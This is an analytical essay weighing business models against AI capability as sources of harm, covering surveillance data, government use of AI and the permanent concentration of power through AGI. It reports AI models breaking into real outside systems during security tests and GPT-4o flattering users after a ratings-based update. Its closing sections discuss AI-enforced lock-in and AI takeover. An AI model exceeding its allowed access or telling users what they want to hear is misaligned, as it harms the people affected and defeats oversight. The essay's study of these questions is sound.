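The weaker AI systems mostly support Zuboff's view that the danger comes from the business model. Facebook and the translation service both use machine learning, but only Facebook gains when people stay to argue. But business models without ads can also be harmful. Viljoen objects to Clearview AI's face recognition for the police, which needs neither advertisers nor especially strong AI. Zuboff's broader definition might cover Clearview, since the company took its pictures from the web without asking.

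Incidents with stronger systems support the claim that the danger comes from capability, because the same kind of failure happened at companies with opposite business models. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google, which both depend on advertising, have confirmed that their own models entered real companies' systems during tests.

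Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would be better off with one of ChatGPT's expensive plans, which have higher limits and no ads. Removing the ads from the free version would not make those plans any safer.

Comparing these four cases is enough to show that neither claim explains all of them, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Facebook and a translation service differ in much more than how they make money, and even the stronger AI of 2026 is weaker than the systems that worry safety researchers most.

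### What a business model does explain

How a company is paid affects how much it wants people to use its product. Suppose each chatbot answer costs the company 1 cent in computing. A subscriber who pays $20 a month costs $2 to serve if they ask 200 questions and $15 if they ask 1,500. The company wants the subscriber to renew, but every extra question reduces its profit. If each answer instead carries ads worth 1.5 cents, every extra question earns the company half a cent. Charging business customers by the amount of text creates a similar incentive, because the company earns more when the AI writes more than the job needs.

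Companies have reasons besides advertising to prolong conversations. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. The model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

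ChatGPT had no ads at the time. A defender of the business-model explanation could plausibly say that OpenAI wanted to keep subscribers or gain users, but part of the cause lies in the training method. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that five leading AI assistants all tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and that people rating answers often preferred the ones that agreed with them. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would risk the same result.

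*Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* argues that a chatbot's humanlike manner leads people to reveal more about themselves and makes them less eager for regulation. Its main example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose users complained of a "lobotomy" when the company removed its romantic features. The paper connects this to surveillance capitalism, but Replika sells subscriptions, and lonely people who depend on a chatbot are profitable as subscribers too.

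Ads have even less to do with what happens to the conversations afterward. Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often for weeks or months. The company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). After filing for bankruptcy in October 2026, it planned to auction the service along with the chats. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office.

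Forty-two attorneys general objected, pointing out that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only publicly named bidder was formed a day before the company picked it. Maryland's attorney general asked the court to change the terms of the auction (quoted in Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

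In early December Character.AI announced a winning bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would get user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The price, which includes the service itself, is less than $2 for each remaining American account. So the chats cannot have been worth very much, but in a bankruptcy even cheap assets go to whoever will pay creditors for them.

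Véliz warned that stored data may pass to a worse owner. This could happen at any company that keeps readable conversations, whether it sells ads, subscriptions or neither, because any company can go bankrupt. A buyer of Marlinspike's chatbot Confer couldn't read its users' conversations because they are encrypted, and the encryption would still protect them if the business model changed.

### What it leaves unexplained

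Companies often have stronger AI than they sell. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. Every developer has some gap like this, because it has to test a model before releasing it, and its staff can use the model in the meantime. Ads and subscriptions don't create the gap and might even shorten it, since a company earns nothing from customers for a model they can't yet use.

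Military use doesn't depend on the business model either. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) note in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policies in 2024. That was two years before it first sold ads in ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Google made most of its money from ads, while Anthropic sold none. Anthropic has since entered a legal fight with the department, so a company's own policies can matter even where its business model doesn't.

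Zuboff also told Naughton that surveillance capitalists employ few people, fewer than General Motors did in the Great Depression. She saw this as one way surveillance capitalism had cut the old ties between business and society. But Anthropic had only 5,300 employees in September 2026, and its revenue in the first half of that year was about $3 million per employee. Companies that sell software seem to need few employees, whoever pays for the software.

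Feldman and colleagues blame the profit motive as a whole. They argue that generative AI needs so much data that any company seeking profit will be drawn toward surveillance capitalism. They also imagine a chatbot that helps someone build a house, finds the contractors, takes a cut of each payment and can shut out a contractor who works too slowly. This arrangement would confer real power without any advertising. Their alternative is AI built like Wikipedia, by volunteers from material people have willingly supplied.

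A volunteer project is the fairest test of the puppet-master claim because it removes profit. It could avoid taking people's data without asking, and nobody would gain from keeping users hooked. But suppose the volunteers built a model as good at breaking into computers as Claude and let everybody download it. Criminals could then use it, and nobody could withdraw it. The volunteers' good motives alone would not prevent misuse or stop one group from having the only strong AI, which is what Forethought fears. Free distribution would make that monopoly less likely, but it would also make misuse easier.

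### Incentives and the choice of capabilities

On an intermediate view, business incentives determine which capabilities companies build and who gets to use them, and the capabilities then create dangers of their own. A company that sells ads has a reason to build AI that is good at holding attention and recommending products. A company that sells work to businesses has a reason to build AI that can replace employees.

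Anthropic fits this description. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, its coding tool Claude Code and its enterprise customers bring in more than half of its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do so. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to attempt an intelligence explosion.

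If that is right, Zuboff's remedy would probably strengthen the incentive to replace workers, which is what Drago and Laine worry about most. A ban on targeted advertising would reduce surveillance, but AI companies would then have to earn more by selling AI that does work people now do.

How a company makes money also affects who gets access to its AI. Altman has a point that ads let people use AI without paying, and OpenAI reports more than a billion weekly users. This spreads access to the public version of a product, but not control over the company. Anthropic's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, Rijo reports, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. A few people therefore have the final say on many of the most important questions at both companies, even though Anthropic sells no ads and Meta makes almost all its money from them.

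The technology can also influence the business model. As a nonprofit, OpenAI promised to work without needing a financial return, but in 2019 it added a profit-making arm to raise money. Feldman and colleagues see this as profit defeating good intentions, but it also shows how expensive strong AI is to build. The Information describes OpenAI's push into advertising as an attempt to help cover its AI costs.

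### Telling the three views apart

Researchers could begin by putting the same questions to ChatGPT accounts with and without ads, using the same model for both, and comparing how often ChatGPT recommended advertisers' products and how hard it tried to keep the conversation going. A clear difference would support Zuboff's view of advertising and suggest that OpenAI had broken its promise. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had no effect on OpenAI's measures of users' trust, but people can trust a chatbot that is steering them. Even if the answers were the same, the ads might still influence how OpenAI trains its next model for everyone, so this test could miss the larger effect.

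If capability is the source of the danger, companies with equally strong AI should have serious accidents about equally often, however they earn their money. The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google fit this prediction, but there are few of them, and outsiders mostly know about those the companies disclosed. If ad-funded companies turned out to have many more accidents with equally strong models, the business model would look much more important than it does now.

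On the intermediate view, companies with different sources of income should gradually build different things. As its ad business grows, OpenAI should put more effort than Anthropic into shopping and entertainment, and less into agents that do office work. At present both companies are racing to automate programming and their own research. This is only weak evidence against the intermediate view, because ads provide such a small share of OpenAI's revenue that the two companies' incentives are still much alike. If OpenAI approached its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue and still built much the same systems as a rival without ads, competition over capability would better explain what the companies build.

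## Government surveillance with commercial data and AI

A government may want a technology company's data or AI, however the company earns its money. The concerns of AI-safety researchers and critics of surveillance capitalism overlap most on government surveillance, because both groups fear a state that can watch everyone cheaply.

### The fusion scenario

Zuboff most fears the joining of state and corporate surveillance, which she calls "fusion". After the 2024 US election, she thought it had arrived. *Notes from the New Frontier of Power* describes "the fusion scenario" as a trade in which companies use their information to serve the state, and the state lets them keep taking data and protects them from regulation at home and abroad.

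Zuboff dates the start of this trade to September 2001. The year before, most members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had decided that websites would not protect privacy voluntarily and proposed a federal law. After the attacks, according to Peter Swire, who had been President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, Congress "lost interest in regulating information usage in the private sector". Intelligence agencies also now had a reason to want companies to keep collecting data. The US Constitution limits the government's own searches but gave little protection to records on a company's servers, so agencies could get from companies what they could not easily collect themselves. Zuboff calls this unwritten policy "surveillance exceptionalism". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a program called PRISM, which by then was collecting data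 from nine companies, including Google and Facebook.

Swire was in a good position to know, and the dates fit, since Google was building its advertising business in the same years. But the attacks explain only part of what happened. The commission's proposal relied heavily on telling people about data collection and letting them choose. Zuboff considers that approach too weak, so the proposal might have left much of Google's business intact. The commission also asked Congress for strict limits around 2012, long after the 2001 attacks, and Congress still passed nothing. Zuboff gives other reasons for this inaction, including lobbying and both parties' belief in free markets.

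### From a weather app to a government database

Suppose a man lets a weather app use his phone's location. The app passes the location to an ad auction, along with an advertising ID that identifies the phone. Every company invited to bid receives this information, even if it loses. Google alone sends such data to 4,698 firms in the United States, according to research that Zuboff cites.

Some companies that receive location data sell it to brokers, who combine it with data from other apps and resell it. PPC Land's *ICE wants ad tech companies to help with surveillance investigations* describes a 2024 investigation in which WIRED found more than 3 billion phone coordinates for sale, tracking American military and intelligence workers in Germany. One phone's coordinates showed a commute to the US Army's European headquarters. Anyone could have bought the data, and the Pentagon could not stop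 the sale.

Government agencies can buy commercial data. Police generally need a warrant to force a phone company to hand over a customer's long-term location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court extended similar protection to location histories held by Google. But both rules come from cases in which police compelled a company to give up data. As Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) explains, courts have not directly decided whether buying the same kind of data also requires a warrant.

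The purchased record has an advertising ID but no name. This offers little protection, because a phone that is at one house at night and one office during the day can usually be linked to a person through other records. The government holds many such records itself. To find waste and fraud, President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to give designated officials access to their unclassified records and remove barriers to sharing them. The next month, the IRS agreed to help immigration officers find people's addresses. A federal judge blocked that sharing in November 2025, finding that it probably violated tax privacy law.

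Finally, someone has to work out what the combined records mean. A detective can do this for one suspect in an afternoon, but police used to have too few people to do it for a whole city, however much data they had.

### What the Stasi's readers would cost today

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran into this limit with the mail. By 1988 it had 189,000 unofficial collaborators as well as its full-time employees, according to the BStU, the agency that kept its files after the regime fell. It had about one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans. An American agency with the same ratio would need nearly 1.9 million full-time employees.

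Arno Polzin describes the work of the Stasi's mail department in *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a collection from Germany's federal archive. The department had just over 500 staff in Berlin and about three times as many in the districts. Machines steamed letters open and glued them shut again, and the Leipzig office alone could process up to 1,000 letters in a shift. The Stasi also had the equipment to listen to up to 4,000 phone calls at once. It had too few people to run all these machines and study what they collected.

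According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, one reader could read about 800 letters a day. Polzin doubts that anyone could keep this up, but the figure gives a generous upper limit. If the department's 2,000 employees had all done nothing but read, they would have read 1.6 million letters a day. At an assumed $50,000 per employee, the department would cost $100 million a year today.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a million tokens cost $1 and a model uses 1,000 tokens on each letter, including its instructions and a short report. Reading 1.6 million letters a day would then cost $1,600 a day, or $400,000 over 250 working days. That is 0.4% of the cost of the human readers, and it would be 4% if tokens cost ten times as much. If Polzin is right that people read more slowly, the model's cost advantage is larger.

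This calculation assumes that the messages are already digital and that the government can access them, which encryption can prevent. It also leaves out the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one letter in 100, it would raise 16,000 false alarms a day. Checking them all would take 80 people, each reading 200 letters a day, though a government willing to punish innocent people could skip the checking.

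An AI model that read letters would not have replaced the Stasi's 189,000 collaborators, who reported what people said in workplaces, churches and kitchens. Nobody wrote much of this down. Today some of it would appear in messages, and phone location data would show who had met whom, but collecting the rest would still require an informer or a microphone.

### Evidence from China

The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They cite Zuboff for the idea that behavior-predicting technology could strengthen autocrats. To test it, they combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts.

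They first asked whether unrest led local police and security agencies to buy more facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below a province, with itself over time, while accounting for nationwide changes. About 18 extra incidents of unrest (one standard deviation) led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Most prefectures had far fewer than 18 incidents, so the usual effect was small.

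A local economic slump or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped determine whether it also broke out in a particular prefecture. Unrest that they could attribute to the weather had a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the first estimate.

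They then tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest led to less of it in places where police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the difference came from police use of the technology rather than general wealth or modernity. Security agencies that had bought more AI also hired fewer police afterward and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. This is rare direct evidence for the safety researchers' claim that AI can replace some of the people a government needs for surveillance.

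Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data depend on what the news reported, although they argue that censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest.

The companies also gained. Within two years of its first contract with a security agency in a restive area, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Access to government data may be part of the reason. One police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The state could supply data to companies, the reverse of Zuboff's fusion scenario, and neither the state nor the companies needed an advertising market.

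### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses data from the advertising market. In September 2023, an inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had bought location data without following privacy policies or writing adequate rules, and that one official had tracked co-workers. The Daily Beast's *ICE Buys Sinister Tool Built to Map Your Everyday Movements* reports that ICE said in January 2024 it had stopped buying such data.

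ICE resumed buying cellphone location data in September 2025. It paid a company called Penlink $2 million for two products, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). Webloc lets an officer look up which phones were in an area at a certain time and where else they have been. Tangles searches social media, tries to identify faces and assesses the feelings expressed in a person's posts.

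404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations of Hundreds of Millions* quotes an ICE document on the product's "billions of daily location signals from hundreds of millions of mobile devices". Even if that meant only 200 million phones, $2 million would be one cent per phone. In January 2026, ICE asked the industry what else companies could offer, according to Biometric Update's *ICE seeks industry input on ad tech location data for investigative use* (2026). ICE described the request as market research, not an offer to buy.

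More than 65 Democrats in Congress have asked for a new investigation. *Van Hollen Joins Wyden, Espaillat and Over 65 Democrats*, from Senator Van Hollen's office, reports their complaint that the Department of Homeland Security still has no policy on commercial data. They also call the earlier purchases illegal, although the inspector general criticized the missing safeguards more than the purchases themselves. Senator Wyden's office accuses ICE of stonewalling Congress. The ATF canceled its own advertising-data tool in the summer of 2026, but Biometric Update's *ATF drops adtech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data* notes that this left the legal question open.

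ICE could get the data without the kind of bargain that Zuboff describes between the president and the technology giants. The giants' auctions had already spread the data so widely that Penlink, a small and little-known Nebraska company, could sell it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic already supplied the department and wanted its contracts to keep excluding the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

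In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), justified the first exception by noting that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

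The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* reports that an undersecretary, Emil Michael, argued that mass domestic surveillance was already unlawful, so the department would never do it. The department gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, or it would end their partnership and label the company a "supply chain risk". By Amodei's account, it also threatened to use a law on defense production to make Anthropic remove the exceptions. He replied that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

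Both sides could be describing the law correctly. Wiretapping a whole city without warrants would be illegal, as Michael said. Buying a city's phone locations and having Claude search them might be lawful, though some people would call that mass surveillance too. A promise to obey the law therefore doesn't settle whether the department could do that. The department still had a reasonable objection that a private company would be limiting the military beyond what the law requires.

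Courts have since split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but permanently blocked broader measures, such as telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

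On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), the court's main point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The court does not hear appeals from California, so its decision did not overturn Lin's. Anthropic was considering its next step.

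In the fusion scenario, Zuboff expects companies to serve the state in exchange for protection. The dispute complicates this because Anthropic, which sells no ads, refused to provide one kind of service, and the government tried to punish it.

### Data, capability or law

East Germany lacked capability, as the Stasi could open far more letters than it could read. The Chinese study also suggests that capability matters, because the same weather led to less unrest where police had better technology.

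The American case depends more on law. ICE stopped buying location data after an official investigation and resumed under a different administration. The difference was whether anyone made the agency stop. Phones were broadcasting their locations throughout, and using Webloc to find the phones near a building doesn't require advanced AI.

Zuboff's remedy would do more to limit government surveillance than to limit chatbots that persuade people or systems that replace workers. If companies did not collect location data for advertising, Penlink would have far less to sell. But a government would still have tax files, border records and its own cameras. The Chinese police built their system largely from sources like these.

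Refusals by AI companies offer less protection. Sorting short messages by subject is easy enough for language models that anyone can download, so a government that Anthropic turned away could run one on its own computers. Anthropic's contract terms matter more for harder work, such as planning an investigation from thousands of unrelated records, where the best models have a larger advantage.

There is a strong case for requiring the government to get a warrant before buying any data it would need a warrant to demand. The rule would work only where courts can enforce it. East Germany's constitution protected the privacy of the mail, but the Stasi opened letters anyway. After reunification, German courts convicted hardly any of the officers responsible, because the criminal law against opening other people's letters applied only to postal workers and those acting for the post office.

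## Whether AI could make concentrated power permanent

Despite its secret police, East Germany lasted only 41 years. In October 1989 tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig, the security forces let them pass, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist. Many AI-safety researchers fear that a regime with advanced AI could permanently avoid such an ending. Permanence is most likely what their argument adds to the older critique of data power, because those critics mostly describe something that a determined parliament could still undo.

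### From switching costs to lock-in

Situations can be hard to escape for different reasons.

- *Switching costs* are what someone loses by leaving one arrangement for another. A person who quits Facebook may lose touch with friends who stay, though that cost would mostly disappear if they all left together.
- *Path dependence* means that an early event, which could easily have gone differently, shapes what happens much later. More than half of the world's railway track has rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, because early English engineers copied the mine railways they knew.
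- *Entrenchment* happens when people use power to keep it. A president might fill a court with allies, who then set aside the limit on presidential terms.
- *Lock-in* is close to irreversible. The extinction of the dodo is a simple case. Politics offers no agreed example, so researchers imagine one, such as a world government whose AI police enforce the same constitution for a million years.
- An *existential catastrophe* has to be a permanent loss on the scale of humanity's whole future. Lock-in can cause one but need not. A permanent, reliably enforced ban on slavery would be lock-in, and few people would call it a catastrophe.

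Lock-in is hard to define precisely. The philosopher Toby Ord used it to mean a future that is almost impossible to change. William MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, objects that this leaves out a central case, a dictator who could free everybody but never will. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which says lock-in happens when great uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. MacAskill admits that this makes lock-in a strong form of path dependence, with no sharp line between them.

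### What Zuboff meant by "no exit"

Zuboff wants to dispel the "aura of inevitability" that she thinks benefits the large technology companies, though her own writing can make surveillance capitalism sound permanent. In 2022 she wrote that nearly all economic, political and social life now runs through these companies, and she called this a practical and psychological condition of "no exit".

Following the sociologist Ronald Jepperson, Zuboff holds that an institution is strongest when routine keeps it going and nobody has to campaign for it. Outside shocks, collective action, conflict with a rival institution or internal contradictions can break the routine, and the institution may then decay, recover or return in a new form. On this view, having to fight is a sign of danger, so the technology companies' heavy spending on lobbying suggests that their position is less secure than it looks.

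Zuboff writes that democracies pose an "existential" threat to surveillance capitalism because they can still pass and enforce laws to abolish it. She fears that surveillance capitalism will win what she calls a "death match" with democracy and take over democracy's functions. But nothing in her theory makes such a defeat permanent, since a defeated institution can return.

The history of platforms supports her view that they can fall. News Corporation bought the owner of MySpace, then the leading social network, for $580 million in 2005, and sold the site six years later for a reported $35 million. Its users had faced the same switching costs that supposedly trap people on Facebook. Google has lasted much longer, handling about nine in ten of the world's searches for more than fifteen years. An American judge ruled in 2024 that it had kept its search monopoly illegally. In September 2025,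 nearly five years after the government sued, he ordered it to share some data with rivals and restricted its deals for default placement, but let it keep its Chrome browser. An earlier American case went further. AT&T, which had dominated the country's phone service for most of the century, gave up its local networks in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit.

These cases show that companies can lose their power, and Google had to obey the judge. But the business model can survive a company's decline. Facebook replaced MySpace and collected far more data, and TikTok, which later took users' time from Facebook, also sells targeted ads.

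### The argument for lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make a far more durable kind of power possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They say little about how likely anyone is to use AGI to establish such power.

The argument begins with how an institution could preserve its goals. A written constitution can survive for centuries, but its authors won't be alive to explain how it applies to a new technology. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that understood its founders' wishes in detail and consult it about each new case. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

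Computers can also keep such a mind from decaying. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of damage before the next check, and the institution restores whatever most copies agree on. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world so that one earthquake or fire could not destroy them all.

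The institution also needs AI systems that carry out the stored goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than companies do today. It could settle for AI of roughly human ability, spend years testing each system, and ban competing systems that were stronger but less reliable. If it feared that its AI systems were changing as they learned, it could restart an original copy and ask whether it approved. A very cautious institution could stop research in philosophy and technology to avoid exposing its systems to arguments or inventions that might change their goals.

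Such an institution would have no trouble with succession. In 1969 Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and said he was leaving everything "tied up, and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped turn Spain into a democracy. An AI system that reliably followed Franco's wishes would not have helped do that, and it would not have aged. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of it.

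Those copies would also leave nobody inside the regime to rebel. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rely on far fewer human supporters. Everyone else could still revolt, so Finnveden and colleagues consider a regime assigning an AI system to watch each of them. They estimate that renting a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Running one all year would have cost nearly $88,000 per person watched, several times the world's average income. After a hundredfold fall in the price of computing, it would cost less than $900. They think a regime could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building powerful weapons or escaping its reach.

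The last requirement is that no outside power can defeat the regime. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after twelve years, although he had promised it would last a thousand. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance over the world, perhaps because most of the great powers agreed to set it up. They conclude that it could then pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

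*AGI and Lock-in* makes a stronger case for storing goals and fending off enemies than for keeping AI systems faithful, where it cannot identify and exclude every source of change. Holden Karnofsky, who is sympathetic to the idea of lock-in, called his own earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). At the time, he could point only to some informal notes by Riedel for more detail. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail.

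### How long is permanent?

A regime can last a very long time even if it is vulnerable. If it has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its half-life, the number of years after which its chance of having survived drops to one-half, is roughly 0.69/*p*.

| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
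|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

Even the last row falls far short of the claim in *AGI and Lock-in*. A half-life of a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million, nearly 30,000 times lower than 2%.

Reducing the risk that far means dealing with every cause of collapse, including the rare ones. Suppose the 2% consists of 1% from coups, 0.5% from popular revolts, 0.3% from the rulers' own decisions and 0.2% from foreign powers. AI that ended coups and revolts would reduce the total to 0.5%, for a half-life of about 140 years. That would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but the US Constitution has already lasted longer.

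MacAskill answers that the risk of losing power need not stay constant. A government might first make it very likely that it will hold power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period were twice as long as the one before, and the government had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, and a 36% chance of surviving twenty, or more than 10 million years.

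The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that rulers can keep doubling the time for which they are safe, which would be difficult. East Germany's leaders also spent decades improving their controls, and they still lost power. One useful point in MacAskill's idea is that people could lose their last good chance to stop a regime long before it has the technology to last forever.

### How autocracies have ended

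Real autocracies have been much less stable than the ones in these examples. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, which ruled for a combined 4,587 years. If all of them had fallen by 2010, the average yearly risk of falling would be about 6%. If 50 were still in power, it would be 5%, which implies a half-life of less than 14 years. So a regime with a 2% yearly risk is already unusually secure.

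The rate depends on what counts as the same regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one monarchy. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, count new regimes after the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. In the countries and years that both projects cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487. Both totals include democracies.

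The fall of a regime often brings little freedom. According to Geddes and colleagues, about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Autocrats, like the platforms, have been easier to remove than the system they belong to. A country could therefore remain unfree for a very long time even if no single ruler or party achieved lock-in.

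Coups, once the main danger to autocrats, accounted for as much as half of their removals in the 1960s and 1970s but later for less than 10%, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Popular revolts' share of removals rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings. Automated soldiers could prevent both coups and revolts if they were loyal, though the engineers behind them might then threaten a ruler as generals once did.

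Dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime remained in power through the following year in 87% of cases. Even where power depends heavily on one person, the figure is about 80%, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). An immortal ruler would therefore not make most regimes much more secure. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an estimate that, without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

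A leader's death has more effect on a regime's ideology than on its survival. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Mao's party still rules China, but it gave up much of his economic program after he died. A count that stops after a year may also leave out slower changes, such as Spain's, where the first free election came 19 months after Franco died.

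Rulers themselves cause many of the other endings. Djuve and colleagues, whose data cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, found that the most common endings were coups and changes guided by the people in power. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Daniel Treisman (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately chose to share or give up power in up to about a third of cases. In more than two-thirds, they were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened them. For example, Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war and soon lost power. Chile's Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 vote on his own rule that he had expected to win.

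Good AI advisers might have warned both governments, and MacAskill expects better forecasting to make this kind of blunder much rarer. Wealth from AI could also help regimes survive, since Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to collapse in poor countries and countries with weak growth. But rulers might ignore good advice, and a dictator who punishes generals for bringing bad news might also retrain an AI system until it stopped reporting any.

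### Faults, rivals and second thoughts

Keeping many copies of an AI system protects it from damage, but the copies share any mistake in the original. If they all misunderstand the constitution in the same way, a vote among them will confirm the misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues would give the copies different information and compare their answers, which would catch some but not all shared errors. They are also unsure whether hackers could do worldwide damage to a system with so much power in one place.

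*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people through fear, but AI agents don't fear prison. Automation would also leave these states with many unneeded, angry citizens. The point about fear is a good one when a regime deploys AI before it can control it. But angry citizens would threaten a regime much less if its automated police were loyal, so the two dangers are not independent.

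Unreliable AI would not necessarily give power back to people either. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody learns to align AI systems but companies keep building stronger ones, the systems will probably end up in charge. That would defeat the dictator's plan but still leave humanity powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) finds that the most radical versions of this outcome require AI to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this to be speculative.

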